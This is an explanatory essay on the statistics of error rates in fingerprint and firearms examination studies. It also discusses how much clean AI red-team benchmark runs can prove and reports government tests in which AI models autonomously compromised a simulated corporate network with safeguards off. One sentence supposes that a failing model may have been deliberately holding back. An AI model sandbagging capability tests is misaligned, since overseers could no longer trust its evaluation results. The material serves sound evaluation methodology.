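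More examiners would not have helped much. With ten times as many people judging the same 24 prints, the study would have had 13,590 decisions but an effective sample size of only about 1,100 at a ρ of 0.02. Even with unlimited examiners, the effective sample size could not exceed 24 divided by 0.02, or 1,200. The researchers would have needed more prints to learn more. The table also doesn't account for dependence among the many decisions each examiner made, which arises because some examiners are more error-prone than others.

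Kaye and Stern mention another way to handle dependent observations, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the study's own data and measures how much the results vary. This method is no use when the study found no failures, because the new samples won't contain any either.

Test prompts for AI systems have the same problem. Writers often produce them from a few templates, changing a name or a chemical but keeping the rest of the sentence. If a system has learned to refuse that sentence pattern, it will probably refuse every version, so ten refusals provide little more evidence than one. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, an analysis of tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers, Kaur (2026) calculates that groups of ten prompts with a ρ of 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9. For 520 prompts, the effective sample size is then about 270.

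Putting 270 into the rule of three gives a bound of about 1.1 percent instead of 0.57. Kaur warns that this method is only rough and recommends a model in which the failure rate varies from one template to the next. With the same ρ, that model gives about 0.8 percent. The corrections differ in size, but either one makes the bound weaker than the one calculated from the number of prompts alone.

Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, one of its earlier language models, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led to an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Readers can use the published count to estimate the share of prompts that lead to such an answer, with a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But users receive single answers, and readers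 can't calculate the rate per answer because the card does not report how many of the 1,640 were more harmful than a refusal.

### Which claims a clean benchmark run supports

Suppose an AI system gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000. It would get through 520 independent prompts without a failure 59 percent of the time (0.999^520). Its developers could truthfully report that they observed no dangerous answers, and a somewhat worse system would often pass too. To keep the chance of a clean result below 5 percent, they would need 2,995 prompts. If the system failed on one prompt in 100 instead, 299 would be enough.

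Kaur uses this arithmetic to argue against the common views that a clean benchmark run shows a system to be safe and that such a run is worthless. The value of a clean run depends on how rare the failure is. Kaur compares two hypothetical systems, one of which fails half as often as the other. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the worse system passes 59 percent of the time and the better one 77 percent. Someone who began with even odds of having the better system should raise that probability only to 56 percent after a clean run. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the better system is almost 14 times as likely to pass, so a clean run is good evidence of having the better system.

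The following table shows how many independent prompts a system must complete without failure to support each claim. The figures come from the formula for a clean result and agree with Kaur's.

| Claim | Worse system fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The result favours the better system by 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| The worse system would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
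| The result favours the better system by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The result favours the better system by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The strength of evidence needed depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. If a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the system is safe, it should ask for evidence that favors safety by 100 to 1. That takes 915 prompts if failures happen once in 100 prompts, and more than 92,000 if they happen once in 10,000.

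Kaur sets the practical limit at 100,000 independent trials. Below a failure rate of about 1 in 72,000, a clean result of that size favours the better system by less than 2 to 1, and Kaur concludes that developers should then look for a different kind of evidence rather than run a bigger benchmark. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and automated testing can easily send more prompts than that. But testing is probably limited by the number of different prompts, because prompts from the same templates are not independent and so add little, just as extra examiners would have added little to the 24 prints.

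Comparison with a system that fails half as often also requires a fairly large number of prompts. If the alternative never fails, evidence of 10 to 1 at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,302 prompts, half of the 4,602 in the table. Anyone who quotes such numbers should therefore say which two systems they are comparing.

Kaur reports that, with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure whenever the worse system's failure rate is above about 1 in 750, and 1.4 times as strong at a rate of 1 in 100. This surprising claim needs care, because the two results don't always favor different systems. At 1 in 100, the worse system would fail about five times in 520 prompts and the better one between two and three times, so even a single failure is evidence that the tested system is the better one. Kaur acknowledges that a single failure can switch from favoring the worse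 system to favoring the better one, which happens at about 1 in 375. The two results favor different systems, with the clean one stronger, only between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. For rarer failures, the single failure is much more informative.

Kaur also compared these requirements with eight existing test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5 percent when a system fails 1 time in 100, but none is large enough when it fails 1 time in 1,000. The suites are older ones, such as AdvBench from 2023 and HarmBench from 2024, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much testing developers do in late 2026. The number of items needed does not depend on a suite's age. The suites also measure different things. The largest is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, and the smallest tests whether systems refuse harmless requests.

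Showing an improvement is harder than bounding a single system's failure rate. Kaur estimates that if the old system fails once in 100 prompts and the new one half as often, testers need to run about 3,700 prompts on each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23 percent.

Improving a test can help more than lengthening it. Kaur imagines an expert attack campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold, as much as they would after a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable systems, a failed attempt raises the odds by only half. A high success rate against unsafe systems is therefore not enough. An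 expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one to the previous answer, has still run only one test.

To find out how often an attack campaign succeeds against unsafe systems, testers must try it on a system they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such systems but almost never report the success rate. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether a campaign failed because the system was safe or because the attack was weak.

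### Proving a capability and proving its absence

One confirmed false identification shows that fingerprint examiners' error rate is above zero, but no number of correct answers could show that it is zero. Tests of AI capabilities have the same asymmetry. One genuine success proves that a system can do a task under the test conditions, but a failure does not show that the system would also fail on another attempt or with a different approach.

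*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reports a test of three OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated company network. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem halted its twelfth. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

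The abstract of the full report, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that the network had been through a security review and that no one had deliberately planted a way in. The models worked without human help. Their cyber safeguards were off, so the institute cautions that the results do not show how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

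Because of these conditions, the successes do not show that either model could break into a defended network or manage without the head start. Within those conditions, though, the capability is beyond reasonable doubt, and one genuine success would have been enough to prove it. The other runs help to show how reliable it is. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 give a lower confidence bound of 78 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate. But all 12 took place on one network, so the 78 percent applies only to that network, just as results from 12 examiners judging a single print would apply only to that print.

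GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, but the newer models' successes help. If every model had failed, the network might have been impossible to break into. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did break in, which provides the kind of check Kaur asks for. A model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra at this task would very rarely fail several times in a row, so GPT-5.6 Sol was almost certainly worse at it, unless it was holding back. It might still be able to succeed occasionally, because a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt will fail 12 times in a row 28 percent of the time.

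## Why one study cannot show how much results vary

A confidence bound accounts for chance variation within one study, but not for how the result would have changed if other researchers had recruited other examiners, picked other prints and written other instructions. Measuring how much those choices matter requires repeating the test with different ones. PCAST made such repetition a condition of foundational validity, and firearms analysis did not meet it.

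### Six criteria and one firearms study

PCAST listed six criteria for studies that could establish foundational validity:

1. The study has enough examiners and enough samples, and the samples represent the range and quality seen in real cases.
2. Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with have any information about the correct answers.
3. The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance.
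4. People or organisations with no stake in the outcome run or oversee the study.
5. Other scientists can obtain the data, software and results.
6. Separate groups carry out several studies and reach similar conclusions.

A good enough study could meet the first five criteria on its own, but no study could meet the sixth.

Firearms examiners compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. In a study published in 2014, the Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory unconnected with law enforcement, sent 218 examiners 15 problems each, using 25 new pistols of the same make and calibre. In ten of the 15 problems, the questioned sample and the known test fires came from different guns. The examiners' 2,178 answers to these problems were 1,421 exclusions, 735 inconclusive answers and 22 false positives. The false positive rate among the 1,443 conclusive answers was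 1.5 percent (1 in 66), with an upper bound of 2.2 percent (1 in 46).

PCAST considered the Ames study the only properly designed study of firearms analysis, and concluded that the method fell short of foundational validity solely because there was no second one. It left admissibility to the courts, but wanted the expert to report the Ames error rate if a court admitted the evidence.

David Kaye found this puzzling. In *PCAST on “Foundational Validity,” Evidentiary Reliability, and the Admissibility of “Firearms Analysis”* (2016), he pointed out that PCAST meant foundational validity to correspond to part of Rule 702, so a method without it should fail the rule. He thought a court could still admit the evidence if it sat in a state with a different rule, rejected PCAST's definition as the legal standard, or disagreed that the existing studies fall short.

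None of these explains why jurors should hear an error rate from a study that PCAST thought insufficient. The two positions are consistent if the number describes only the study. Examiners in the Ames study made one false identification in every 66 conclusive different-source comparisons. Repeating the test would not change that, and jurors who will hear the identification anyway are better off knowing it. The positions conflict if the number describes firearms analysis in general, which PCAST thought one study could not establish. PCAST was careful to attribute the rate to "the one such study to date". But it also explained the upper bound as the highest value the actual false positive rate could reasonably have, and jurors who hear "1 in 46" will probably take it as a limit for all firearms examiners.

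PCAST (2017) was more flexible in its addendum. It said that scientific validity should require at least two properly designed studies, but that judges had to decide whether one such study, together with weaker evidence, was legally sufficient.

PCAST had already been flexible about fingerprints. Its fourth criterion requires an outside body with no stake in the outcome to help run a study, but no such body helped run the FBI study. The Miami-Dade researchers had not published in a peer-reviewed journal. By PCAST's own figures, the false positive rates in the two studies differed 25-fold, so it is hard to say that they reached "similar conclusions". Fingerprint comparison still passed, while firearms analysis failed even though its study was more independent.

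### When five examiners make most of the errors

Hardly any examiners in the Ames study had a false-positive rate near the average. Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false positives. Every examiner had ten different-source problems, so as a group these five wrongly identified a gun in about 40 percent of theirs. The other 213 made two errors in about 2,130 problems, or 0.1 percent.

A repeat of the study could easily include two such examiners or eight. If each made four errors and everyone else again made two in total, the false positive rate among conclusive answers would be about 0.7 percent with two and 2.4 percent with eight. The higher rate is above PCAST's upper bound, which assumes that errors are independent. If the five had declined to take part, the rate would have been about 0.14 percent.

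Because one study includes many examiners, researchers can use it to estimate how much results vary between examiners. They can't use the same method to estimate how much results depend on the choice of guns, the instructions or how examiners were recruited, because those were the same for everyone in the study.

### What a second and third study add

Statisticians who combine studies often describe each result as a sum of three parts:

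observed rate = general average + this study's difference from the average + sampling error

A larger study has less sampling error, but its size does not reduce its difference from the average, which comes from conditions that apply to every decision in the study. A confidence bound covers the true rate under those conditions, which is the general average plus the study's difference from it. One study cannot show how much of that rate comes from each. The Ames result would fit an average of 1.5 percent with no variation between studies, or an average of 0.3 percent with a great deal of variation.

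To predict the true rate under the conditions of a new study, statisticians use a prediction interval. The standard formula is

m ± t × √(τ² + s²)

where m is the average across the studies, s is the standard error of that average and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates between studies. The calculation usually uses logarithms, since rates can't fall below zero. The multiplier t depends on the number of studies minus two, so the formula needs at least three. With three studies, t is 12.7 for a 95 percent interval. It drops to 4.3 with four studies, 3.2 with five and 2.2 with 12.

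Two studies can show a difference in results, but any estimate of the spread rests on that one difference. If the logarithms of the rates are normally distributed and sampling error is negligible, the 95 percent confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from less than half the observed value to about 32 times that value.

### How much of the 25-fold gap was real

According to PCAST, the FBI study found 6 false positives in 3,628 conclusive comparisons with a wrong source, a rate of 0.17 percent. If the FBI and Miami-Dade studies had the same true rate and the errors were independent, the observed rates would rarely differ by more than a factor of about two.

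Most of the gap came from the Miami-Dade study's miscounted denominator and from errors that could not have happened in the FBI study. The table below compares the FBI rate with different versions of the Miami-Dade rate. All the rates exclude inconclusive answers.

| Miami-Dade errors and decisions | Calculation | Rate | Compared with the FBI study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As PCAST counted them | 42 / 995 | 4.2% | about 25 times |
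| All errors and all conclusive decisions | 42 / 3,687 | 1.1% | 7 times |
| True source absent | 3 / 956 | 0.31% | 1.9 times |
| True source absent, per wrong person offered | 3 / 2,868 | 0.10% | 0.6 times |

The third row is the closest match to the FBI study's single pairs. The remaining gap is less than twofold, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in this direction more than a quarter of the time. So these two studies are not good evidence that fingerprint error rates vary between studies.

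They don't show that the rates are stable either. Offering three wrong people should have raised the Miami-Dade rate and the lack of lookalikes should have lowered it, so the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. PCAST warned that the studies could not be compared directly because they differed in design, in difficulty and in how closely they resembled casework.

The corrected figures also strengthen PCAST's case that fingerprint comparison is foundationally valid. Its sixth criterion requires studies to reach similar conclusions, and the corrected figures come much closer to meeting it than the ones PCAST relied on.

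### What the design can do to a result

Older firearms studies show how much the design of a test can matter. In a closed-set study, examiners match questioned bullets or cartridge cases to known guns, and the correct gun is always among them. An examiner can get every answer right by choosing the closest match. In casework the correct gun may be missing, and then the closest match is wrong.

Examiners may guess that the set is closed without being told. In one study, the researchers acknowledged that participants could have done so from the answer sheet. Answers also constrain one another. If an examiner decides that cartridge cases A and B came from the same gun, case C must match both or neither. The head of the US Defense Forensic Science Center compared such tests to a Sudoku puzzle, and the centre commissioned the Ames study because it was dissatisfied with them.

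PCAST compared four closed-set studies with the Ames study and a partly open study. In the partly open study, two of the 15 questioned samples came from a gun that was not in the set, and its rates cover only those two samples.

| Design | Inconclusive answers | Wrong identifications among conclusive answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed set (four studies) | 23 of 10,230 (0.2%) | 2 of 10,207 (0.02%) |
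| Partly open set | 138 of 330 (42%) | 4 of 192 (2.1%) |
| Separate comparisons (Ames) | 735 of 2,178 (34%) | 22 of 1,443 (1.5%) |

PCAST concluded that the closed-set design had made the false positive rate look about 100 times too low. Its conclusion that the rate looked too low is convincing, but the factor of 100 comes from comparing rates that count different kinds of correct answers. In the closed-set studies, the true source was always present, so the 10,205 correct answers were identifications. In the other two rows, the correct conclusive answers were exclusions.

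A fairer comparison uses the different figures that the US Department of Justice published for the partly open study, 11 wrong identifications and 2,734 correct ones. By those figures, 0.4 percent of identifications were wrong, compared with 0.02 percent in the closed-set studies, a gap of about 20-fold. Some of the gap may be due to the different guns, but it is still very large for a change that has nothing to do with the examiners' skill.

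The Department of Justice defends closed-set studies on three grounds. The studies used guns made one after another on the same machinery, which can leave unusually similar marks and make the comparisons harder than most casework. Some studies included more questioned samples than known ones, so examiners could not work out the last answers by elimination. Examiners also receive evidence in groups in casework.

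The similarity of the guns is a good reason to take the studies seriously as tests of difficult comparisons. But if the comparisons were that hard, it is striking that examiners hardly ever erred or answered "inconclusive". The likeliest explanation is that having the right gun in the set helped them. A committee of firearms specialists had also argued that evidence arrives in groups. PCAST replied that experts in court testify that a particular gun fired a particular piece of ammunition, not about their ability to sort a collection.

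### What later studies found

The FBI researchers retested some of their examiners about seven months after the first study. According to PCAST, 75 examiners made no false positives in 476 conclusive comparisons with a wrong source, which gives an upper bound of 0.63 percent on the false positive rate. The same examiner had previously got four of those comparisons wrong. This is reassuring about those four mistakes, but the retest used examiners and prints from the original study, so it can't show how a different study would turn out.

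In 2021 Eldridge and colleagues published a black-box study of palm prints in which 226 examiners had a reported false positive rate of 0.7 percent. Palms are larger than fingertips and pose different problems, so this result is only a rough guide to the error rate for fingerprints.

The largest new fingerprint study came from the FBI and Noblis, a non-profit research organisation that had also worked on the 2011 study. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) tested 156 examiners on pairs found by searching the FBI's current fingerprint database. A larger database is more likely to contain someone whose print happens to resemble the latent print, so the researchers looked for a rise in false identifications, but did not find one.

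Each examiner was assigned 80 pairs from different sources and 20 from the same source. On the different-source pairs, 0.2 percent of responses were false identifications, 69.8 percent were exclusions and 12.9 percent were inconclusive. In the remaining 17.2 percent, the examiner judged the latent print unusable. Leaving out inconclusive answers and unusable prints gives a false positive rate of about 0.3 percent.

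One participant made most of the false identifications, and without that person the rate would have been less than half as high. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, report 11,394 responses to different-source pairs. About 23 of these were false identifications. The responses covered only 151 pairs, and the study's latent prints came from 23 people, so the effective sample size is much smaller than 11,394.

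These are the three main fingerprint studies, with inconclusive answers left out:

| Study | Examiners | False positives | Rate | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI, 2011 | 169 | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| Miami-Dade, 2014, true source absent | 109 | 3 of 956 | 0.31% | 0.8% |
| FBI and Noblis, 2025 | 156 | about 23 of 8,000 | 0.29% | about 0.4% |

With three studies, the standard prediction interval can be calculated. The weighted average is about 0.26 percent, and the rates differ by no more than chance would explain, so the estimated variation between studies is zero. Even so, the 95 percent prediction interval runs from about 0.03 to 2.5 percent, or from 1 in 3,600 to 1 in 40. The interval is this wide because three studies give a very poor estimate of variation, even when they happen to agree.

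Some statisticians choose the multiplier using the number of studies minus one rather than minus two, which narrows the interval to between 0.12 and 0.56 percent. Both intervals are probably too narrow in one respect, because they treat every decision as independent. The standard formula gives an interval covering almost every possible rate when PCAST's figure of 42 out of 995 is used for the Miami-Dade study.

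The best-supported false positive rate for volunteer examiners in fingerprint tests is therefore about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of conclusive comparisons with a wrong source, or between 1 in 600 and 1 in 300. A new study could plausibly find a rate of 0.1 or 0.6 percent, and a rate above 1 percent would be surprising but not impossible. In a 2012 study that PCAST listed but did not consider a validation study, examiners made 17 false positives in 711 conclusive comparisons, or 2.4 percent. PCAST's upper bound of 5.4 percent for the Miami-Dade study is well outside even the wider prediction interval.

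Two of the three studies came from the same organisations, so the three only just meet PCAST's demand for separate groups. Another independent study would add more than another FBI study of the same size.

In a second large firearms study, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), the estimated false positive rates for 173 examiners were 0.66 percent for bullets and 0.93 percent for cartridge cases. Thirteen examiners made 54 of the 112 errors of all kinds. The false positive rates include inconclusive answers in the denominator. Calculated the same way, the Ames rate was 1.0 percent. The two studies' rates look similar enough to meet PCAST's sixth criterion, although the Ames Laboratory took part in both, so the groups were not fully separate.

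The agreement depends on how one counts inconclusive answers. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, counted 1,910 inconclusive answers among 2,891 responses to bullets from different guns. Some examiners never excluded a gun on the basis of its fine marks, possibly because of a laboratory policy. The FBI does not allow such exclusions unless the examiner has a gun of the same make and model. For the examiners who never made these exclusions, the false positive rate was 0.4 percent with inconclusive answers included and 100 percent without them, because the only conclusion they could reach about different guns with the same general features was a false identification.

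Luby and Kadane propose a way to tell whether inconclusive answers come from the examiners or from the samples. Suppose eight examiners each judge four items, and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. If two examiners answered "inconclusive" every time and the other six never did, the inconclusive answers come from the examiners. If all eight found the same item inconclusive and no others, they come from the item. Real studies fall in between, so Luby and Kadane measure how much the share of inconclusive answers varies between examiners and between items. They then treat the examiners' part of that variation as the proportion of inconclusive answers that might be errors.

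This is more sensible than counting all inconclusive answers as right or all as wrong. Those extremes give false positive rates of 0.1 and 21 percent for the FBI fingerprint study. For bullets, they give 0.8 and 58 percent among examiners who made exclusions. The upper figures are far too harsh, as Luby and Kadane acknowledge, because some samples do not contain enough detail.

### Whether validation needs a fixed set of criteria

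The Department of Justice rejected PCAST's approach in a formal statement. It accepted that none of the six criteria was controversial on its own, but objected to disregarding any study that fails even one of them. PCAST had compared validation studies with clinical trials, and the department replied that the US drug regulator's guidance is non-binding and allows other designs. The international standard for testing laboratories likewise requires validation to be as extensive as the application needs, but does not prescribe a particular kind of experiment.

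The department preferred convergent validity, an approach that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had used in a report on fingerprints. Reviewers look at the whole body of research, on the view that studies with different weaknesses can support one another. The department said that about 20 firearms studies with various designs had found false positive rates between 0 and just over 1 percent. It regarded this consistency as a good indication of the method's potential rate of error.

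The department is right that a study can be useful without being perfect. PCAST evidently agreed, since it accepted two fingerprint studies that did not meet all its criteria. But convergent validity only works if the studies have different weaknesses. If one study uses easy samples and another uses unusually skilled examiners, comparing them can help reveal the bias in each. If every study relies on volunteers, averaging the results gives a more precise estimate for volunteers but no information about other examiners.

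Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reviewed 28 firearms studies and found that they did share their main weaknesses:

- None of the researchers had calculated beforehand how many examiners and guns they needed.
- None showed that their examiners, guns and ammunition were representative of casework.
- Nearly all handled inconclusive answers in ways that could make error rates look too low.
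- None gave valid confidence intervals that allowed for repeated use of the same examiners and guns.
- Nearly all failed to deal properly with missing answers.

Cuellar and colleagues concluded that combining the studies could not overcome these flaws and that firearms examiners' error rates remain unknown. Khan and Carriquiry (2022) had similarly argued in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* that black-box studies in general cannot support any statement about a whole discipline's error rate, because of how researchers recruit examiners and handle missing answers. This matters because, in the Ames results, the presence or absence of five people could change the error rate tenfold.

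"Unknown" may be too strong if it means that the studies provide no information. *Towards cumulative forensic science* (Chin, Growns and colleagues, 2026) argues that a study with any one of the flaws can still contribute to a larger body of evidence. But it agrees that the research as a whole must avoid the flaws, and that firearms research does not appear to have done so. This position seems the most reasonable, and it supports the department's general principle but not its conclusion about firearms.

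The department's table of studies also looks more consistent than the research behind it. Several of its figures give the share of identifications that were wrong, which, unlike a false positive rate, depends on the mix of samples. Two entries, 1.2 and 1.7 percent, are above the department's stated maximum of "just over 1.0%". Another entry is zero, for a 2003 study of eight FBI examiners. Stephen Bunch, a co-author of that study, later estimated how many of its comparisons were independent and, according to PCAST, arrived at an upper bound of 4.3 percent.

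The Department of Justice also argues that error rates depend on the examiners, samples, instructions and laboratory procedures, and so cannot "travel from place to place". That argument is hard to reconcile with the department's use of this table, because if it is true, a low average across 20 studies can't establish a potential error rate for the whole method either. It would be better to measure the variation, which takes more studies by separate groups.

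When PCAST's report came out, the department said that PCAST had overlooked many suitable studies. PCAST asked for them and reviewed more than 400 papers that respondents had cited. According to PCAST, the department replied in late December 2016 that it had no additional studies to offer.

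## From test conditions to casework

Volunteer examiners in the three main fingerprint studies made false identifications in about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of conclusive comparisons of prints from different sources. A defendant faces one examiner's opinion about one latent print. PCAST cautioned that foundational validity does not show that this examiner is competent, that the print resembles those in the studies, or that the test conditions were close enough to casework. A difference in any of these respects could make the real error rate higher or lower, and repeating the same kind of study would not show by how much.

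### Poor prints and close lookalikes

The Miami-Dade results, grouped by the researchers' difficulty ratings, neither confirm nor rule out PCAST's suspicion that poor latent prints lead to more false identifications:

| Latent prints | Wrong identifications, true source present | Wrong identifications, true source absent | Inconclusive answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest | 0 of 229 | 0 of 129 | 73% |
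| Middle | 20 of 1,426 | 0 of 620 | 22% |
| Easiest | 19 of 1,522 | 3 of 610 | 6% |

Examiners seldom reached a conclusion about the hardest prints. When the true source was absent, they reached only 41 conclusions, all correct exclusions. Finding no errors in 41 comparisons gives an upper bound of 7 percent on the error rate, and these 41 involved just six latent prints. So if a case rests on a smudged print, the study can't show that the error rate is close to 0.3 percent. The rate is probably higher, because an examiner who identifies someone from a print that most colleagues would call inconclusive is less cautious than they are.

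The study also provides no error rate for prints on paper or cardboard, because Pacheco and colleagues used only non-porous surfaces.

The source of the known prints also matters. Police sometimes send an examiner the prints of someone they already suspect for other reasons, and sometimes search a database for the prints most similar to the latent print. An innocent person found by a search is more likely to have a confusingly similar print. In an Australian experiment that PCAST describes, 37 experts made 3 errors in 444 comparisons with database lookalikes and none in 444 comparisons with prints chosen at random. The difference is in the expected direction, but three errors are too few to be sure the difference is real.

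Both FBI studies used lookalike prints from a database, so their error rates are probably too high for cases where police found the suspect in some other way. The rates may be too low for a database search, because the studies measured errors per pair of prints and a search can give the examiner ten candidates. If each candidate is no more confusing than the pairs in the studies, a rate of 0.2 percent per pair means a risk of up to 2 percent per search.

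### Volunteers who know they are being tested

The Miami-Dade researchers could reach about 1,700 examiners, but only 109 completed the first round, and 84 were left by the third. That is unsurprising, since the researchers estimated that the three rounds would take 65 to 80 hours in total. PCAST cites Koehler's argument that better examiners are more likely to volunteer, which would make the error rate higher in casework than in the studies. Nobody knows how much higher, because nobody has tested the examiners who declined. But a few examiners make most of the errors in these studies, so the measured rate could be noticeably too low if even a few weak examiners stayed away.

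Examiners in all three studies also knew they were taking a test. People in many fields perform differently when they know someone is watching, so PCAST wanted jurors to hear that the rate in casework may be higher. *Blind testing in firearms* adds that test samples differ from casework in packaging and paperwork, so examiners can tell them apart even if supervisors ask them to treat both alike.

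Examiners probably take more care in a test, and some may answer "inconclusive" to avoid a recorded mistake. But they could also take less care, because a wrong answer in a study can't send anyone to prison. The 35 apparently clerical errors in the Miami-Dade study suggest that some participants filled in their answer sheets carelessly. A laboratory might have caught many of those errors before issuing a report. On balance, examiners' awareness of being tested probably makes the studies' error rates too low, but the evidence for this is indirect.

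### What the examiner knows about the case

In casework, an examiner may learn that the suspect has confessed or that a witness has picked them out. PCAST thought such information could raise the false positive rate above the rate in the studies, where examiners had no such information.

The best-known experiment shows that outside information can change an examiner's mind, though here it led examiners away from a match rather than toward one. Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match in a real case five years earlier. They led the examiners to believe that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Four of the five no longer judged their pair to be a match.

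A second experiment, at a convention of identification specialists, tested whether a suggested answer would cause examiners to make errors. Two groups of the 43 examiners saw a suggested conclusion with each pair of prints, and a prominent expert also told the more heavily pressured group that the conclusions were his own. According to PCAST, these two groups made no false identifications in 69 conclusive comparisons with a wrong source, while the control group made one in 43 such comparisons. Pacheco and colleagues report that the suggestions made examiners more cautious, whereas untrained people given the same test tended to follow a wrong suggestion.

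This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment was small, and the participants knew they were in one. An examiner who hears from a detective that a suspect has confessed may react differently. The risk is plausible, but nobody has measured it well enough to adjust an error rate for it.

The known print itself can also influence examiners. FBI researchers found that after seeing the known print, examiners changed the features they had marked on the latent print in more than 90 percent of identifications. In the Mayfield case, the first examiner reinterpreted five of seven original points to fit Mayfield's print better. The FBI now requires examiners to record what they see in the latent print before they look at a known one. But examiners can reinterpret features in a study as easily as in casework, so the studies' error rates include at least some of this effect.

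### The claim of a 0 percent error rate

Verification by a second examiner should bring the error rate below the studies' headline rates, which describe examiners working alone. In its 2015 press release about the Miami-Dade study, the Office of Justice Programs said that examiners had "a 0% false positive, or incorrect identification, rate" when an independent reviewer verified their decisions. The National Institute of Justice repeated the claim on its web page *Evaluative Research*.

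The figure comes from the study's third round. The researchers showed examiners an identification another participant had made and asked them to agree, disagree or answer "inconclusive". Of the 532 answers, 517 concerned correct identifications and only 15 concerned wrong ones. Examiners disagreed with the wrong identification in 13 of those 15 answers and answered "inconclusive" in the other two.

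Zero out of 15 gives an upper bound of 18 percent. The 0 percent is the share of wrong identifications that a second examiner approved, not a false positive rate in the usual sense. The false positive rate of the whole procedure would be that share multiplied by the first examiner's false positive rate. With a share of 18 percent and a first rate of 0.3 percent, the result would be about 0.05 percent. The 15 answers are decent evidence that verification helps, because even at the upper bound it would catch more than four fifths of errors like these.

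However, most of the study's 42 wrong identifications looked like clerical errors, and a second examiner should easily notice that someone has written down the wrong finger. Pacheco and colleagues do not report how many of the 15 answers involved such errors. If most did, the test provides little information about lookalike prints that could fool a careful examiner.

Pacheco and colleagues sent out 17 of the 42 errors for verification and got 15 answers back. They write that they sent out the remaining errors under "biased conditions", in which examiners also saw that someone had already verified the identification. This is a small correction to PCAST, which noted that only 15 of the errors had gone through verification and that the results for the other 27 were missing. Under these biased conditions, examiners agreed with a wrong identification in 3 of 85 answers, or 3.5 percent, with an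 upper bound of about 9 percent. Because the researchers do not link these answers to particular errors, readers can't tell how many of the 42 would have survived verification.

The press release did not mention those three answers. A rate of 3.5 percent would still be good, but "independent" was misleading even for the original 15 reviewers, because they knew that the first examiner had declared an identification, as verifiers do in many laboratories.

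Verification also failed to confirm about 6 percent of the correct identifications. Second examiners disagreed with 15 of the 517 and were inconclusive about another 15.

### Whether two error rates can be multiplied

The Department of Justice argued to PCAST that if two examiners would both have to make the same error, "the rates should be multiplied". The FBI study's rate of 1 in 604 would then become about 1 in 365,000. PCAST replied that this works only if the two examiners' errors are unrelated. The errors may be related, because both examiners look at the same prints and a pair that misleads one may well mislead the other.

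Suppose examiners wrongly identify 0.3 percent of pairs from different sources. If every pair is equally difficult, two examiners working separately will both be wrong on about 0.0009 percent of pairs, or 1 in 111,000. Suppose instead that 99 pairs in 100 never mislead anyone and the remaining pair misleads 30 percent of examiners. The average error rate is still 0.3 percent, but both examiners are wrong on 0.09 percent of pairs, or 1 in 1,100, which is 100 times as often. Verification by a second examiner then catches 70 percent of the first examiner's errors instead of 99.7 percent.

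In general, for two equally skilled examiners who work separately,

chance that both are wrong = (average error rate)² + variance of the error rate between pairs

The department's calculation leaves out the second term. In the example with one misleading pair, that term accounts for 99 percent of the result.

There is good reason to think pairs do vary. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute disagreements between examiners partly to the images and partly to each examiner's own threshold for reaching a decision. In the Miami-Dade study, 3 of 97 examiners matched the same latent print to the same wrong finger. For that print, a second examiner would have repeated the first one's error about 2 percent of the time, roughly 14 times the study's overall rate of naming the wrong person. This was the study's worst example, so it overstates how often errors are usually repeated, but it shows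 that two examiners can make the same mistake.

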